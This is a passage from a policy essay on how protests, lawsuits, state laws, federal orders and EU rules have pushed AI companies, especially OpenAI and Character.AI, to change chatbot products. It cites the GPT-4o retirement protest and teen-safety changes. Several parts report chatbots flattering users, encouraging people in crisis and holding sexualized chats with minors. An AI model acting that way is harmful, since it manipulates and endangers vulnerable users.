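Landemore acknowledges that the chatbot users in the first tier do not represent humanity and that companies would control the models that summarize their answers. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and tended to understate moral differences between societies. Having several models check one another would leave a better record of disagreements, but a few companies would still own all the models.

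She replies that many respected constitutions also began by excluding people, especially women, and that later generations corrected this. But the correction often took a century or more, so the comparison is less reassuring than she intends. An interim draft could also be hard to replace. Companies might train models on it and governments might cite it before the first assembly met, and its supporters could point to hundreds of millions of responses. An expiry date would reduce this risk.

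As with the Facebook votes, a random sample of a few thousand people would probably measure opinion better than a much larger consultation. The main benefit of asking so many people would be political, because a company would find it more embarrassing to ignore them.

Landemore relies heavily on embarrassment of this kind. The finished text would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but she expects governments and campaigners to invoke it until it is hard to ignore. She also suggests excluding those who refuse to take part from joint safety research and from favourable terms for buying chips. Those penalties would probably influence a developer more than the text would, but the governments and companies that control research and chips would have to agree to impose them.

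## Whether AI companies respond as platforms did

No public consultation has clearly made an AI company adopt a rule it did not want. But in August 2025, angry customers got OpenAI to reverse a product decision in three days. Since then, AI companies have changed their products amid lawsuits, letters from state officials and new laws, often sooner than social media platforms did.

### The protest over GPT-4o

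On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released its GPT-5 model and, without warning, removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, the default for the previous 451 days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how ChatGPT's Reddit forum filled almost immediately with complaints from users who had lost a tool they worked with or felt they had lost a friend. That Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return, and admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on "was a mistake".

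OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the reversal to lost subscribers. Within days GPT-4o was a standard option on every paid plan, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it, for instance at work. Among most posts, about 15 per cent made demands about users' rights, compared with 16 of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed". Lai suggests that the lack of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. That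 is plausible, but 31 posts is a very small sample, and the full set came from only 381 accounts.

For the second removal, OpenAI (2026) gave users notice, announcing on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that the earlier feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had warmer styles and more settings for tone. Fifteen days is short for "plenty of notice", and Platformer had recommended several months.

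Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February, which OpenAI carried out despite the protest. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten each, so this was a small and very committed group. OpenAI's figure of 0.1 per cent of users choosing the model nevertheless understates how many people wanted it, because most users were on the free plan and could not select it. If one user in twelve was paying, as in December 2026, about 1.2 per cent of those who could choose the model did so.

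In Steinsson's theory, users lose power as a platform grows, but ChatGPT did not change that much in six months. The August protest probably succeeded because OpenAI had surprised many paying customers at once and could fix the problem by switching a model back on. By February, OpenAI had a replacement that most of those customers accepted. The protesters lost the model, but OpenAI built some of what they liked about it into its successors, a concession about as large as those Facebook's users won in 2006 and 2010.

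Other outsiders wanted OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. The company had withdrawn an update to the model in April 2025 for being too flattering, and families who sued the company blamed the model's tendency to please users for encouraging people in crisis. Some people called this behavior manipulation, while others valued it as warmth. OpenAI did not cite the lawsuits as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, but when outsiders want opposite things, a company can usually find some who support whatever it decides.

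### Lawsuits, letters and a California law

Section 230 shielded platforms from most lawsuits over what their users wrote, but a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model. Carozza and Nossel (2025), who both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that legal experts largely agree these answers will not get the same protection. Families were therefore able to sue over chatbot conversations within three years of ChatGPT's release.

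Companies announced many of their changes for teenagers soon after some form of legal pressure:

| Pressure | Change that followed |
|---|---|
| October 2024: Megan Garcia sues Character.AI, which offers chatbots with personalities, over her 14-year-old son's suicide | Within a day: crisis messages and a notice after an hour of use |
| December 2024: two Texas families sue Character.AI | Within days: a separate model for teenagers |
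| 25 August 2025: 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about sexualized chats with children | 29 August: Meta says its chatbots will no longer discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance with teenagers |
| 26 August 2025: the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sue OpenAI | 29 September: parental controls in ChatGPT |
| October 2025: California passes a chatbot law, and regulators question Character.AI | 29 October: Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s within a month |
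| December 2025: 42 attorneys general demand safeguards against flattering and delusional answers | 18 December: OpenAI's rules for under-18s, then age prediction in January |
| June 2026: Florida sues OpenAI | August: teen accounts in ChatGPT |

The lawsuits and letters seem at least to have made the companies announce changes sooner, because so many changes so close to the pressure are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the order of events does not prove that each pressure caused the change that followed it. Character.AI could not have built its first safeguards in a day, so it must have been working on them before Garcia sued. OpenAI had announced its plans for age prediction in September 2025, three months before the December letter. Meta was also dealing with a senator's investigation and a Reuters report that its internal rules allowed "sensual" chats with children.

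Meta's change comes closest to directly addressing the case of the dieting fifteen-year-old. It came four days after the attorneys general sent their letter, which was not binding. But promised changes to a chatbot's training can take months to affect its answers, and they may never help a teenager who says she is 19.

California's law, SB 243, applies to "companion" chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must publish a procedure for handling talk of suicide and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law came into force about 14 months after Garcia's lawsuit, faster than any binding duty that legislators or regulators placed on social media. The delay is closer to three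 years if counted from 2023, when users of the companion app Replika were already reporting distress.

SB 243, which Newsom signed into law, does not mention diets. The same day, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the bots could foreseeably encourage disordered eating, among other harms. He said it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had unusual leverage over OpenAI. Because a nonprofit controlled the company, OpenAI could not restructure its business without their agreement. In September 2025 they wrote to the company about the deaths of young users. In October they let the restructuring proceed on binding conditions, including that a safety committee on the nonprofit's board could stop the release of a model. They could do this only because they acted before the restructuring was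 over. Afterward, they would have needed a lawsuit to get the same conditions.

### The cases still in court

On 14 October 2026 eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, went further and sued OpenAI. They filed separate suits, but they used the same lawyers and their complaints share long identical passages. With Florida's suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

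The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include dangerous medical advice and failures to discourage suicide. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and of using flattery and imitated emotion to keep people talking. Much of this follows the case against Meta, which had agreed less than two months earlier to pay the states billions of dollars.

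A deception claim uses a company's own promises against it. The complaints cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings on its app. If outsiders persuade a company to make a public commitment, that commitment may therefore support a later deception claim even if the company ignores it. But lawyers may advise companies to promise less, which would make specifications and safety policies vaguer.

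Private suits are growing in number too. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated cases in California. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father says the chatbot led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. People in Myanmar spent years trying to get Facebook's attention from abroad, but a Lebanese family can now at least bring its complaint to a judge in OpenAI's home city, although the court may still reject it.

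These cases have produced few rulings. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's suit and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. Settlements can compensate families and change products, but they set no precedent for later cases.

The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that AI companies were adding safeguards for children somewhat faster than social media companies had. ChatGPT had teen accounts less than four years after its release, while Instagram took 14. ChatGPT's teen accounts do not allow romantic chats or any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user.

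Some remedies from social media would do little to protect teenagers who use chatbots. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, points out that a two-hour limit or a night-time cutoff would also stop teenagers from getting help with homework. Such limits would not protect a teenager who is dieting, since a chatbot can write a harmful meal plan in under a minute.

### Governments as customers

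On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favour. The order bound only the agencies, so a developer could ignore it but would lose the sale.

Little money was at stake at first. Within weeks OpenAI and Anthropic were each offering their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar, presumably in the hope of larger contracts and goodwill. OpenAI published a test of political bias in its models that October, and Anthropic did the same in November. The order probably encouraged both companies to publish these tests, but each had already called even-handedness a goal, so the order's effect is hard to measure. In December the White House budget office told agencies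 how to put the two principles into contracts. It asked mainly for documents about the models and a way for users to report bad answers.

Ruth Appel's 2025 paper *Position* observes that complaints about political bias have spread from social media companies to AI companies. Some of the methods have spread too. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. In an August 2025 settlement, Meta agreed that he would advise it on removing political bias from its AI. Meta can ignore his advice, but almost nobody else outside the company has a contract to advise it on this.

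A buyer's conditions can take effect much sooner than a statute, but they may last only as long as the buyer wants them. The next president could revoke the order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

### Governments as regulators

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, early compared with social media law. The act's strictest ordinary duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess students, and most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards were late, and large European companies had campaigned for a delay. Six days before the duties were to apply, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

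The same amendment added an EU ban on "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs without their consent, and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban came after users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, made sexualized pictures of real women and children around the start of 2026. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and X restricted the feature within weeks. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the scandal.

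Legislators delayed a broad set of duties that few voters had heard of, but quickly passed a narrow one aimed at a harm with obvious victims. The narrow duty was also easier to meet, since a company can stop a product from undressing people in images much more easily than it can prove that a hiring system is fair. But the contrast also suggests that campaigners who need something soon should ask for narrow duties that address harms with obvious victims.

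The postponement did not cover the act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, argues that these rules and SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models, still depend mainly on the companies, which choose their own tests, decide what counts as harmful behaviour and publish the results. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team on ethics in machine learning, contrasts this with European food law, under which public authorities define "safe" and take their own samples.

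The main national arrangement in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. According to Reuters, the administration said in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

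Fixed dates make the accord firmer than most voluntary promises, because everyone will know if a company misses one. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have to use the companies' own standards. Outside auditors also don't guarantee compliance, as Facebook's privacy audits showed. The accord will be more useful if the standards specify what auditors should test and allow them to publish their findings.

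State law is the other route, though Trump tried to narrow it in December 2025 by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. He also promised that his proposed national law would leave child safety to the states. That exception matters a good deal for the dieting teenager, and it helps explain why most of the successful pressure on chatbots has been about children. Smith (2026), in *Politicians couldn’t keep kids off social media. They’ll try again with AI*, finds that leaders of both parties are trying to act before AI is everywhere.

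### Where the comparison with social media fails

AI companies differ from platforms in ways that give outsiders more time to shape at least some norms. Vykhrest, however, warns that there is less time to correct course with AI than there was with social media, because people have adopted AI much faster. This may be true of habits, which form quickly when a billion people start using something within four years.

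People stay on Facebook because their friends are there. A chatbot is useful even if none of a user's friends use it, so users can leave without having to organize. Their threat to leave stays credible as the company grows, which should lengthen the period in which they have influence.

The GPT-4o protest complicates this. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, while 28 per cent of those that gave a reason for keeping the model said nothing else was equivalent. Lai found people who believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o and could not move to another service. A few users did try to leave by making their own versions before the retirement, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Chatbots that remember more about each user will probably be harder to leave, so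 this advantage may shrink.

Easy switching also creates a problem for campaigners. If one chatbot refuses to give a teenager a calorie target, the teenager may get one from another. A rule that binds every company therefore has a greater advantage over a concession from one company than it did with social media.

AI companies earn much of their money from subscriptions and from businesses that build on their models, so an advertising boycott would hurt them less than the 2020 boycott hurt Facebook, which lost little. Subscribers have more power than advertisers. If 1 per cent of ChatGPT's 100 million paying users each cancelled a $20-a-month plan, OpenAI would lose about $240 million a year, roughly twice the highest estimate of what the boycott cost Facebook. Subscribers can also cancel in a minute, without having to persuade executives at large advertisers such as Unilever.

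This gives paying adults more time to have influence, but it doesn't help a fifteen-year-old on a free account. Business customers may have the opposite effect, because they want the models their products rely on to stay the same. The difference from social media is also not permanent. Belli notes that ChatGPT already shows advertisements to some users. Advertisers might one day force OpenAI to act on harmful answers, but a company that sells advertising also has more reason to keep people talking.

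OpenAI seems to be replacing ChatGPT's models faster, although Platformer expected the product's size to make changes slower and more careful. GPT-4o lasted 641 days in ChatGPT, while GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 and was gone by 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outsiders can ask again for a change with each new model, so fast replacement gives them longer to influence any particular norm.

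Frequent model replacement is bad for anyone who works slowly. Adam Raine died in April 2025 after long conversations with GPT-4o. By the time a jury in his family's lawsuit decides whether that model was defective, OpenAI will have replaced it several times. The company can say that the fault is already gone, and the family's lawyers will have to show that the same design choices persist in models they have had little time to study.

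Researchers can collect public posts to see what a social media platform promotes. Belli points out that only the user and the company can see what a chatbot said, so an outside audit may have to rely on people donating their conversations. Harm therefore takes longer to discover, which leaves outsiders less time to shape an AI's values before they become entrenched. Researchers can get around some of this by posing as teenagers, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did, but this doesn't show how often real teenagers receive harmful answers.

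If anyone can download a model's weights, outsiders can influence that model through its developer only until the day of release. Social media platforms had no such deadline, because a company like Facebook could always change its own service. Governments can still act against businesses that build on downloadable models, as the EU does with its ban on nudification apps.

AI companies are committing huge amounts of capital while their products are still young, whereas Facebook grew large before it spent heavily. In August 2025 Altman forecast that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Spending on this scale has all four of Collingridge's signs of inflexibility, and it shortens the time outsiders have to get companies to build less or grow more slowly.

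Its effect on smaller norms is much weaker. A company can stop its chatbot from giving teenagers calorie targets without changing its data centres. The risk is indirect. A company with large bills to pay will be reluctant to adopt any rule that makes people use its products less.

The Trump administration has argued that regulation, especially by individual states, could make American AI laboratories lose their lead over China. Governments did not have this worry about regulating Instagram. The rivalry leaves outsiders less time to influence how fast companies develop powerful models, because any delay seems to help the other country. It has had little effect on rules for children, and no one has made a convincing case that stopping chatbots from flirting with minors would harm national security.

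These differences make it easier for outsiders to influence how a chatbot talks to people, because models change often and customers can leave. They make it harder to influence how much companies build, how quickly, and what they release for anyone to download. A children's charity and a group that wants to slow down the whole industry may therefore give opposite answers about whether it is too late to influence AI, and both could be right.

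### Old missteps and hasty rules

*On moving fast and breaking things.. again* (Napoli and Adi, 2025) argues that governments are repeating the mistakes of social media with generative AI. It identifies three problems from social media governance that recur with AI: governments treated innovation as a principle that should guide policy, relied on companies to regulate themselves, and never set up a regulator dedicated to the industry.

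All three are easy to find in the United States. The federal case against state AI laws rests on protecting innovation. The White House accord is a form of self-regulation in which the companies will hire the auditors. Nine state courts are about to consider nearly the same claims against OpenAI, partly because no national agency is responsible for deciding them. The account fits Europe less well because the Commission has an office for AI and can fine developers, though the postponed duties suggest that worries about innovation matter there too.

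Carozza and Nossel add the familiar problem that advisers lack power. OpenAI set up a council on mental health in October 2025 but did not commit to following its advice. All but one of the members were based in North America, while the company's products were available in more than 150 countries. Carozza and Nossel also complain that OpenAI's published usage rules ran to little more than 1,000 words, compared with about 80 pages for Meta's community standards. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI puts most of its rules for the model's behaviour in the much longer Model Spec.

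Nick Gillespie, writing in Reason in June 2026, takes the opposing view that fear of repeating these mistakes will produce worse ones. He recalls that Mark Zuckerberg welcomed regulation in 2018 while admitting that a company as large as Facebook could comply more easily than a small startup. He thinks AI regulation will also benefit big companies, at consumers' expense. He cites the 2018 law on sex trafficking as a rule that damaged lawful speech and commerce.

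*From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) makes a milder version of the argument. It describes some fears about AI, such as human extinction, as clearly exaggerated, and recommends rules aimed at failures that people can observe and measure. This approach suits diet plans, whose calories anyone can count, but is less helpful for dangers that nobody can measure until they have happened. Collingridge thought people should keep their options open for dangers of that kind.

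The companies' treatment of teenagers gives some support to the worry about large firms. OpenAI could afford to build age-estimation software and a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, while Character.AI, a far smaller company, stopped offering open-ended chats to minors. This single comparison is only suggestive, because the products differ and Character.AI's was arguably more dangerous. But age checks are expensive, and if every state requires a different kind, the companies best able to pay will have fewer competitors. Users would then find it harder to leave, which would weaken one of their main sources of leverage over AI companies.

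Age checks also affect people they aren't meant to restrict. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects in Techdirt that Meta's settlement subjects every user, including adults, to age estimation and requires the company to collect more information about teenagers when it should collect less. The problem is worse with chatbots that estimate age, because people tell them things they would never post on social media.

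These objections are stronger against particular rules than against acting early. The reminder SB 243 requires every three hours costs a small company almost nothing, and the ban on nudification apps gives large companies no advantage. Legislators who want to avoid favouring incumbents could start with rules like these and apply expensive ones, such as age checks and yearly audits, only to companies above a certain size, as the EU did for the largest platforms.
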